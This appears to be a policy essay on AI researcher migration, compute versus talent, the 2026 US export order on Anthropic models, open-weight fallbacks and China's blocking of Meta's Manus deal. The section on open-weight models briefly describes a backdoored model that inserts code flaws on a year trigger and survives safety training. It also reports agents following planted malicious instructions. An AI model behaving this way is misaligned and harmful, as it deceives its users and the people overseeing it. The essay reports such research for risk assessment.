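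The Associated Press report includes a marine scientist who moved to Finland and a former employee of the US weather and oceans agency who moved to Britain. Their work depended on federal grants or a federal employer. The Associated Press found no way to measure the overall change. It names Canada, France, Belgium and Finland as countries that advertise their recruits.

Universities are more exposed to federal cuts than companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose engineers don't need federal grants. Rising private investment has also created more jobs for such engineers. Of the 87 Chinese-origin researchers who stayed in America, 46 were at universities as professors, postdoctoral researchers or doctoral students. If federal cuts reduce the number of doctoral places, they could shrink the next group of AI researchers several years before companies notice. Counts of scientists leaving the country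 would miss this loss because they don't include people who couldn't get a doctoral place.

### Is America missing the next generation?

Sheehan and Zhuang's results support two compatible accounts of America's position, that it is still very good at keeping the Chinese researchers it attracts and that it has begun to miss the next generation because fewer of the best graduates come. A study that followed only the researchers already in America would look reassuring long after arrivals had stopped. If no new Chinese researchers arrived and 2.3% left each year, 79% of the present group would still be there after ten years.

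The case that America is missing the next generation depends mainly on the fall in its share of Chinese-origin authors, from 56% in 2019 to less than 25% in 2025. But the total number of these authors grew about eightfold over that period. America would have needed eight times as many as in 2019 to keep its 56% share, and it got about three times as many. Its universities could hardly have created enough doctoral places to keep up, so its share would have fallen even if Chinese students had been as keen to come as before.

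There are also signs that the United States has become less appealing. Carnegie found that the share of Indian talent working there fell too, although India has no boom in frontier labs like China's. American net migration has also fallen sharply in data that exclude China. Neither result is conclusive, but together they suggest that some of the causes are in the United States, not only in better opportunities for Chinese graduates at home.

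For now, the evidence that America keeps established researchers is stronger than the evidence that it is failing to attract new ones, partly because the second takes longer to appear. Someone who decides against an American doctorate in 2026 might not publish at NeurIPS until 2028 or later.

Admissions records would give a much earlier answer. American universities could report how many people from leading Chinese universities applied, received offers, accepted them, and then failed to get a visa. Fewer applications or acceptances would suggest that America had become less attractive to them, while more visa refusals would show that students still wanted to come. If only offers fell, the problem would be a shortage of places or funding. Chinese universities could help by publishing where each year's AI graduates went.

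It would also help to know how many Chinese students leave America soon after finishing their doctorates. These graduates have fewer ties than established professors and must find an employer, and often a new visa, at the same time, so any change should show up among them first.

Carnegie could check whether departures have risen among researchers in general by re-examining its 2025 sample, which should include at least 1,200 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. At the old rate of 2.3% a year, about 28 of them would leave within 12 months. If the rate had doubled, about 55 would leave, too large a difference to attribute to chance.

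## How much does losing researchers reduce what a country can build?

A survey could detect a doubling in departures from American institutions, but it couldn't show how much less America could build afterwards. Some of those who left would be easy to replace, while others would take a whole line of research with them. The damage would also depend on how much compute their remaining colleagues had and how much of the work AI systems could do.

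### What a departing researcher takes away

The direct loss is the work the researcher would have done, minus the work their replacement does. A lab with twenty candidates of similar ability loses a few months of work. If only three people in the country have led a frontier training run and one of them leaves, the lab may not find a replacement at any salary.

A researcher who leaves also takes know-how that nobody has written down. Papers describe the method that worked and usually leave out the dozens that failed. Partway through a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, the model's error may jump, and someone has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier copy of the model or abandon the run. People who have been through this several times will probably choose better than people who have only read about it. The country keeps this knowledge only if the researcher's colleagues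 learned it before the researcher left.

Other losses take years to appear. A professor who supervises two new doctoral students a year for twenty years trains forty researchers. If the professor emigrates after five years, the other thirty, a few of whom might have founded companies, will need another supervisor or another career.

Departures may also weaken the local cluster of labs, investors and universities that researchers benefit from having nearby. Each departure leaves those who stay with fewer possible colleagues and employers, which may persuade some of them to leave too, so a small loss could grow. The historical evidence for this effect is mixed.

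### What can make up for the loss

Some emigrants come back with skills they could not have learned at home, as Yang Zhilin did before he founded Moonshot AI. But a returnee who starts a lab still needs chips, money and local staff.

Emigrants who stay abroad can still write papers with former colleagues, take on interns from their old university and explain which published ideas are worth trying. Their employers limit this, because labs treat their best methods as trade secrets. But researchers at home can also work out a lot themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small team of academics who nearly reproduced DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several labs also built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model.

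Knowledge moves in both directions, though. Epoch AI points out that researchers move from Mistral to OpenAI as well as from OpenAI to Mistral, and that the richest labs read everyone else's papers. A country that has lost researchers can therefore learn from abroad without narrowing the gap with the countries that hired them.

The chance to emigrate may also persuade more people to train. Suppose 100 students a year would study machine learning if none could leave. The prospect of an American salary attracts another 60, and 40 of the 160 eventually emigrate. The country ends up with 120 researchers a year instead of 100. If the salary had attracted only 20 more students and 40 people had still left, the country would have ended up with 80. The benefit depends on universities having places for the extra students, and it shrinks if the most able people leave.

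### Germany's dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

An economist could best measure the effect of losing researchers by removing some at random, which nobody can do. The closest historical case is the Nazi government's order of 7 April 1933, which forced civil servants of Jewish descent out of their jobs. More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts, according to *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013). A department's losses depended on who happened to work there, not on whether its research was improving or declining.

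A few years later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings, again for reasons unrelated to the research inside. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the two shocks to compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings and equipment. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced it by 0.05 standard deviations. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move an average department from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, and the second to the 48th.

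The effect of bombing faded, but departments that had lost scientists still produced less in the long run. Losing the most eminent scientists did particular harm.

Waldinger's related studies, which Moser and colleagues summarise, help to explain why. Doctoral students did worse after their departments lost professors, which supports the worry about losing teachers. The long decline in output came mainly from departments hiring weaker people afterwards. Losing local colleagues did not make the scientists who stayed less productive, which counts against the simplest version of the cluster argument, that researchers do better work just by sitting near other good ones.

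### What 26 chemists did for American patents

The same dismissals show that a receiving country can gain researchers. Germany and Austria had 535 chemistry professors and postdoctoral fellows, and 93 of them lost their jobs between 1933 and 1941. Of those 93, 26 went on to work in the United States.

Moser and colleagues used patents to identify these chemists' fields. The émigrés had patents in 60 of the American patent office's technology classes. Other German chemists had patents in a further 106, which served as a comparison group to account for general growth in patenting. The researchers counted patents by American inventors in both groups of classes from 1920 to 1970. After 1933, patenting rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields than in the comparison group.

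The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so the researchers looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have been choosing with America in mind. This raised the estimate from 31% to 71%. The researchers think the first figure is too low because antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising areas. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The size of the effect is still less certain than its direction, because the two estimates are far apart and the estimate fell most when the researchers allowed for each field's earlier trend.

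The increase came mainly from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Americans already working in those fields didn't become more productive. The émigrés' own inventions added very little, since they held 157 patents and American inventors received about 1.37 million in the fields studied. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940, and so did the co-inventors' own collaborators. Patenting in these fields stayed high into the 1950s, according to *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that circulated the study.

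Skilled arrivals don't always have this effect. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived, possibly because journals had limited space. Newcomers can create work for others in a growing field, but may displace them if the number of places is fixed. AI labs have been hiring quickly, so their researchers' situation is more like that of the chemists. But AI researchers also share a limited supply of chips, so a new arrival can leave colleagues with fewer.

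### How much of this applies to AI?

The comparison between people and buildings is the hardest part to apply to AI. A chemistry department in the 1930s needed benches, glassware and a roof, and could do first-rate work again once it had replaced them. Frontier AI needs much more equipment. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate by Cottier and others that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models, so most of the cost was computing.

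A shortage of compute also gets worse if nobody deals with it. The world's computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so a country that bought no chips for a year would lose about 70% of its share even if all its data centres stayed open. Waldinger's finding that the effects of physical losses faded therefore probably doesn't apply to compute.

The German losses were also harder to replace. The 93 dismissed chemists were about 17% of the total. Chinese-origin researchers already in America have been leaving at about 2.3% a year, which comes to the same share after eight years. But American labs can recruit replacements from around the world, while German universities had to hire under a dictatorship that excluded many of the best candidates. An AI lab that loses the same proportion of its staff should be harmed less, as long as good people still want to join it.

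The evidence about students and newcomers applies better to AI, because senior AI researchers also train students, choose whom to hire and draw people into the field. If they leave, much of the damage may come later, through weaker recruits and fewer entrants, and would not show up in a count of the country's models the following year.

### How researchers and compute combine

The historical studies measure the effect of losing people and equipment separately. In AI research, the value of one depends heavily on how much there is of the other. Economists often describe this with a formula:

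*Y* = (0.5·*C*^ρ + 0.5·*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is compute, *L* is the number of researchers, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 2 and researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a lab minimizing its costs will use about 20% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it will use only about 5% more, because neither input is much use without the other.

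Suppose a country has a tenth as much compute as a rival, so *C* is 0.1, and doubles its researchers from 1 to 2. If σ is 0.5, output rises from 0.182 to 0.190, or about 5%, because most of the new researchers spend their time waiting for chips. Even an unlimited number of researchers would raise output by only 10%. If σ is 2, output rises from 0.433 to 0.749, or about 73%, because researchers can make up for much of the missing compute by designing better experiments.

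Suppose instead that half of the country's researchers leave. With the same scarce compute, output falls by 8% if σ is 0.5 and by 40% if σ is 2. In a country with a hundred times as much compute (*C* = 10), it falls by 48% if σ is 0.5 and by 14% if σ is 2. So if chips are a poor substitute for researchers, a brain drain does the most harm to countries with plenty of chips, such as the United States. If they are a good substitute, it does the most harm to countries that rely on talented researchers to make up for a shortage of chips.

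The formula treats all researchers as equally good, and it describes research effort, which may not translate directly into progress. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of a discovery is nearly worthless. A country that loses one of two teams working on the same problem may therefore lose much less than half of its progress on it.

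### Estimating σ from four labs' spending

For years, researchers had to guess at σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a value of 1 for compute and scientists, which lies between the two kinds of case. Others used estimates from elsewhere in the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an estimate of 0.7 for workers and capital in American manufacturing, but factory machines have little in common with an AI lab's chips.

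Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ using data on AI labs. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the average wage, the price of compute, the number of employees and the amount of compute used for research. σ is high if labs use much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute.

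Their first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers very good substitutes. Their second gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without more experiments.

The two calculations differ in what they count as an input. The first counts compute itself. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages and labs used far more of it per employee, so they appear to have been replacing people with chips. The second counts the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. Frontier models grew over the same period, so a useful experiment needed more compute. If the price of a unit of compute falls by nine-tenths while an experiment needs a hundred times as many units, the experiment becomes ten times as expensive. The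 price of near-frontier experiments rose faster than wages, and on this measure labs appear to have needed both people and compute.

The value of skilled researchers depends partly on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If a researcher can test an idea on a tiny model and trust the result, extra skill can save a lot of compute. But some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so a lab eventually has to run the full-sized test.

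The data can't settle the question. Labs don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Their second calculation therefore has the same training figures on both sides of the equation, which can distort the result and helps explain why the model fits the data almost perfectly. The ratio may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter much if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, it could badly bias both estimates.

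When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, their first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is too close to 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, to tell whether σ is above or below it. They nonetheless say their results were qualitatively similar in every check they tried.

The table applies the formula to these values. It shows how much research output a country would lose if half its researchers left.

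| Basis for σ | σ | Loss with scarce compute (*C* = 0.1) | Loss with plentiful compute (*C* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs, counting frontier experiments | About 0 | 0% | 50% |
| American manufacturing | 0.7 | 19% | 41% |
| Assumption made in 2022 | 1 | 29% | 29% |
| AI labs, counting all research compute | 2.58 | 41% | 11% |

In the first row, *C* is the number of experiments a country can run. The range is too wide for the formula to give a useful estimate of the damage from a particular brain drain.

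Later work hasn't narrowed the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues called the lab estimates inconclusive in September 2026. They suggest that labs give some teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then measure what each team achieves. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also proposed randomised compute budgets. Such experiments would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers might guess wrong, but they see every day whether a lack of researchers or compute is holding up their projects.

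Compute seems to have mattered more than talent in deciding which labs lead. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and doubts that better ideas can make up for a gap of that size. It also notes that the labs with the most compute produced many of the biggest advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. However, these labs also pay the most and probably have the best researchers, so it's impossible to tell from their success alone how much was due to talent and how much to compute.

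### Who still matters when AI writes the code?

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading labs. If these systems can do a researcher's job, a country can run more copies of a model to replace the researchers who leave.

Several of the labs' own figures suggest this has begun. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

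Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an engineer with an AI assistant may write longer programs. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic's researchers estimated that it made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, a group that tests AI systems, technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

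A lab can replace researchers with AI only if it has good models and enough chips to run them. A start-up in a country with little compute may be unable to replace ten departing engineers, while the American lab that hired them can add thousands of AI agents. Epoch AI expects that within a few years, labs with the most compute could widen their lead by running more of the best automated researchers. Losing human researchers would then matter less to the countries that are already ahead.

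The evidence that some people matter more than others comes mainly from the work AI still does badly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but solve few of the complex debugging problems in AI labs' tests. Trehan and Chopra, whom they cite, found that AI was weak both at carrying out research and at "taste", which means judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Humans' advantage in taste may be smaller than this suggests, because Si and colleagues found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with those of human experts. But ideas that look promising on paper can still fail when somebody tries them.

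*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) assumes that some tasks, such as finding an explanation for an odd result when there is little data, require human judgement. This assumption isn't evidence that AI will never do those tasks, but the paper's model helps show what would follow if people remained necessary for a small part of the work.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and assumes that research needs both. In his model, a large quantity of ordinary research can't replace the few tasks that require exceptional skill. Older models instead add up everyone's work. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

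His formula can be used to compare a lab at three stages. Suppose the lab has 100 human researchers, and 10% of its research tasks still need them. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between AI and human labour, which is a different quantity from the one Whitfill and Wu estimated.

- If the lab's AI systems supply as much labour as 1,000 researchers, losing 50 of the 100 people reduces its research output by about 9%.
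- If they supply as much as 100,000, losing the same 50 people reduces output by about 40%, because the AI systems are waiting for human work.
- If AI can do every task, losing the 50 people reduces output by only 0.05%.

Human researchers therefore become more valuable as AI labour grows, until AI can do the last tasks that needed them. This period may be short. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete removes about 60% of the remaining human-only work, and since 2023 that length has doubled roughly every 131 days. At that rate, more than 90% of the human-only work would disappear within a year. But the estimate is based on test tasks that AI completes only half the time, and a lab may need much greater reliability before it stops employing people to check the results.

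A country could also run short of experienced researchers without anyone emigrating. Junior researchers have traditionally learned judgement by writing code, running experiments and finding out why the experiments failed, which is the work AI is taking over fastest. If labs hire fewer juniors, they will save money now but may have fewer experienced researchers in ten years. That shortage may not matter if AI can exercise the same judgement by then.

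## Does it matter who owns the lab if the researchers stay?

If AI takes over much of a lab's research, a country can make up for departed researchers only if it can use the best models. In a single evening in June 2026, the US government cut off access to two of those models for foreigners, including some who worked for the company that built them.

### The June 2026 export order

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in America and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models running. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards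 against hacking, but said the technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but this one covered every foreigner in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the order. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used that rule before to restrict access worldwide.

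Lawyers doubted that the department had this power, because Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send text to its servers and get an answer back. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. An essay for the Harvard Law Review suggests the department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the order on 30 June while the case was pending. The department can restrict access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

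The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that tools British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built on Fable 5 stopped working. The damage was probably modest, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days earlier. Few organisations can have come to rely on it, and they could go back to an older model. Losing a model they had used for two years would do much more damage.

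Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". The EU also sought an exemption. It had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models. In July the House of Commons science committee concluded that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

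The order is a useful test because it separates the effect of who owns a lab from the effect of where its researchers work. It treated a British researcher in Anthropic's London office as a foreign national, just like a customer in Paris, so having the office in London gave Britain no protection. Americans lost access to the models too, but American ownership helped some of them get one back sooner. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run critical infrastructure, while everyone else was still waiting.

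### The case for owning the lab

A home state can give a company orders that a host state can't overrule. But ownership alone wouldn't have protected Britain in June. If Anthropic had been British-owned with its staff and servers in San Francisco, the US could probably have blocked foreign access just as easily. If it had also had its staff in London but rented American servers, the US could have put pressure on the server company. Only a British lab running its models on British-controlled machines could have carried on, and it would still have needed American-designed chips to train its next model.

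Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%, according to researchers cited in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that decides who can use each machine. If they shut a customer out, that customer could not use the servers, even though they are in Britain.

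The US can also restrict the chips themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have controlled sales of advanced chips and the storage of powerful models' weights in every country. The rule would have put almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies. The Trump administration dropped it, but a future administration could bring back something similar, which would affect domestically owned labs as well as foreign-owned ones.

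A lab's owner also decides how to spend its profits. Alphabet can spend what it earns from Gemini on American data centres. British pension funds can buy Alphabet shares and benefit if the price rises, but they can't make Alphabet build its next model in Britain.

The owner also chooses who sees a model before its release. In September 2026 Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, out of the advance testing of Mythos 5.1. It had never excluded AISI before, and it gave similar American organisations access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic hadn't explained why. IPPR's *Locked in*, a report from a British think tank, says the US government has asked labs to hold new models back from AISI, which may be the reason. American labs had not shut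 AISI out altogether, since OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra the week before.

The owner also decides whether to sell to the military, and its home government has the most influence over that decision. Chatham House reported that on 5 June the Trump administration told federal agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. An American lab therefore risks losing its government's business if it refuses military work. Google didn't need British approval to drop its pledge against AI weapons, although the pledge had covered work done in London. It didn't need approval to put DeepMind's daily management in California either.

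### British warnings in autumn 2026

George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, said in October that the country should have some AI it could use without anyone's permission. Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, reports that he was worried about commercial as well as political pressure on access. A supplier might raise its prices or withdraw an unprofitable product without any order from Washington. Williamson suggested smaller, nationally owned models that start-ups could use, rather than competing with frontier labs, whose budgets the institute can't match.

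The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, warned that Britain might become a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the council asked ministers to work out where Britain needs its own capability and where it can accept dependence. The council also wanted public services to test British models while keeping access to the best foreign ones.

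Businesses were blunter. Technology executives called for £20 billion of investment in an open letter in September (Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). A month later the trade body UKAI said Britain might become a "vassal state" (Woollacott (2026), in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). Companies that sell AI in Britain could expect to receive some of the £20 billion, and the Turing Institute would probably build some of the models Williamson wants. The council's advice deserves more weight because the council has less to gain and accepts that some dependence is fine.

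### The case for keeping the workplace

If a foreign-owned lab stays in a country, the country keeps most of the benefits its government would notice from year to year. Britain, for example, has kept DeepMind's payroll taxes, teaching and spin-offs. A British-owned lab whose researchers worked in California would provide few of these benefits.

A country also has legal powers over the people and offices it hosts. British employment, data protection and national security law applies to DeepMind's London staff whoever owns the company. But a British minister couldn't easily make Alphabet hand over weights that it stores in America. A country can also regulate labs it doesn't host, as Britain can by setting rules for any model on sale there. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on digital sovereignty (2026) cites the view that good regulation matters more than where a technology comes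 from.

But regulating American companies has damaged Britain's relations with the US. The US has pressed Britain to change its online safety rules and its tax on large technology firms, and Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. The two countries signed a technology agreement in September 2025, but it stalled over these disputes within months, and some companies have abandoned investments they had promised alongside it (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). A host country can therefore lose planned jobs and data centres because of a dispute with the owner's government.

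Security relationships are perhaps the most underrated benefit of keeping researchers. AISI needs people who understand frontier models, and London has many of them because DeepMind grew there. Geoffrey Irving worked at DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, although Britain doesn't own a lab near the frontier. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that the institute gives Britain international standing "that capital cannot buy". The Mythos 5.1 episode weakens that argument, because a lab can decline the institute's help.

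Ownership matters most in a crisis that lasts days or weeks, when a government can order its own companies to keep serving customers at home, while a skilled workforce matters over years. If America cut Britain off for good, researchers in London could start building a replacement, but they couldn't have finished one in the 19 days that Fable was unavailable.

### Could a contract secure access?

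A contract protects a customer from a supplier that changes its mind, but it can't make the supplier break its own country's law. Commercial contracts usually excuse a company that stops a service because of a government order, so a hospital that loses access to an AI model this way might get a refund but not renewed access.

The House of Lords Library gives two examples of the problem. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French senate inquiry that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US without French consent. The same year, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. Cutting off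 one official is a much smaller step than cutting off a country, and some analysts doubt that the US would cut off an ally.

A customer could ask the lab to leave a copy of the weights with a trustee in Britain, who would release it if the service stopped. However, the US might refuse to let the weights leave, and few labs would agree to this arrangement. An agreement between governments would be more useful than one with a company, because a government stopped the service in June. But the 2025 technology agreement was only a memorandum of understanding, and the US suspended it after three months.

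### Open-weight models as a substitute

Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, stayed available throughout the ban, and nobody had to ask for an exemption to keep using it. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders said Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance on rivals such as Kimi, though they were arguing against the ban and so had a reason to play down the difference. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model and weakest once the technology has spread.

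Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. An open model with a trillion parameters, such as Mistral Large 4, takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 16 chips can hold the model and leave some memory for running it. If Britain controls 0.1% of the world's computing capacity, it has the equivalent of roughly 17,000 H100s, enough for about a thousand copies. Training a model of that size could occupy half or more of those chips for two months. Britain could therefore run an open model as a fallback much more easily than it could support its own frontier lab, although most of those chips are already in use for other purposes.

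The best open models are Chinese, and governments have reasons to be careful with them. A developer could train a model to behave well in tests and badly when it meets a secret trigger. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in 2024 with a model that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Running a Chinese model on a computer with no internet connection stops it from sending data to China but wouldn't remove a secret trigger, and nobody can check a trillion parameters by reading them. There is no public proof that a Chinese lab has planted such a trigger.

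There is better evidence of ordinary weaknesses. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, and DeepSeek has since released newer models, but a hospital would still want to run that test on any model before giving it access to patients' records. A government could also choose Mistral's models, which are somewhat weaker but come from an ally.

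A downloaded model will keep working, but it won't improve. If developers stopped releasing weights, the best open model's lag behind the best public closed one would grow from about three months to about 15 months within a year. The longer lag would hardly matter for summarising doctors' letters, which an older model can do as well as ever, but it would matter a great deal for defending a power grid, because the attackers might be using the latest model.

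### What different state needs require

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said during the ban that the most capable models were already in use in drones and cybersecurity. Defence therefore needs more control than most public services. The table applies the same reasoning to four needs. It assumes a state can't afford to own everything, so "not needed" means the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

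| State need | Researchers working at home | Home-owned lab | Compute under home control | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Some, to test and adapt models | Not needed | Enough to run a fallback for essential services | Needed, but an older open model will often do |
| Defence | Needed, with security clearance | Needed for the most sensitive systems, perhaps shared with close allies | Needed | Needed close to the frontier, especially for cyber defence |
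| Economic return | Needed for wages, tax and new companies | Needed to decide where to reinvest profits | Helpful, but data centres employ few people | Needed by every business that uses AI |
| Influence over safety rules | Needed to staff a testing institute | Helpful, because a state can compel its own labs; market rules give some influence without one | Enough to run independent tests | Needed before release, which foreign labs can refuse |

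## Can governments stop a sale or a departure?

A government can try to keep a lab under domestic ownership by blocking its sale. China went further in 2026 by undoing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI-agent company, four months after the announcement. It reportedly kept the founders in the country while it decided whether to do so. Britain and the EU can also block sales, but they can't stop founders from leaving.

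### The sale and return of Manus

Xiao Hong and his colleagues set up a Beijing company in April 2022, and its engineers developed the early version of Manus, an agent that could plan and carry out long tasks, such as ranking a folder of job applications, according to Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. The founders added a Singapore company around 2023 and released Manus in March 2025. The Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that spring, and in mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore.

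On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. It then had 105 employees and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Neither company disclosed the price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

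At its launch, Manus ran on models that other companies had trained, so it wasn't a frontier lab. The sale would have given Meta a popular product and the people who built it, without reducing China's ability to train a frontier model.

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would check the deal against its rules on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) adds that they could still travel within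 the country.

It is unclear how formal this restriction was. The Wall Street Journal, which Chambers cites, described it as guidance rather than an exit ban (an official order that stops a person from leaving the country). A foreign ministry spokesperson said he was unaware of the matter (Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026)). But few founders would defy such guidance while the same officials were deciding the fate of their company.

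The commission prohibited the acquisition on 27 April and ordered the parties to undo it. Its one-line statement gave no reasons and didn't name Meta. Meta said it had complied with the law, but it didn't fight the order.

Meta and Manus then had to separate. From the start of June, Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems, and it told its own employees to move their projects off Manus, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August Manus told users that it would soon be independent again and that the law required it to delete some data created since the day of the sale. It gave them until 24 August to download their work (Stanciuc, 2026, *China would not let Meta keep Manus*). By early September the original founders were running Manus as an independent company, according to *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta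 deal collapses* (TechNode, 2026).

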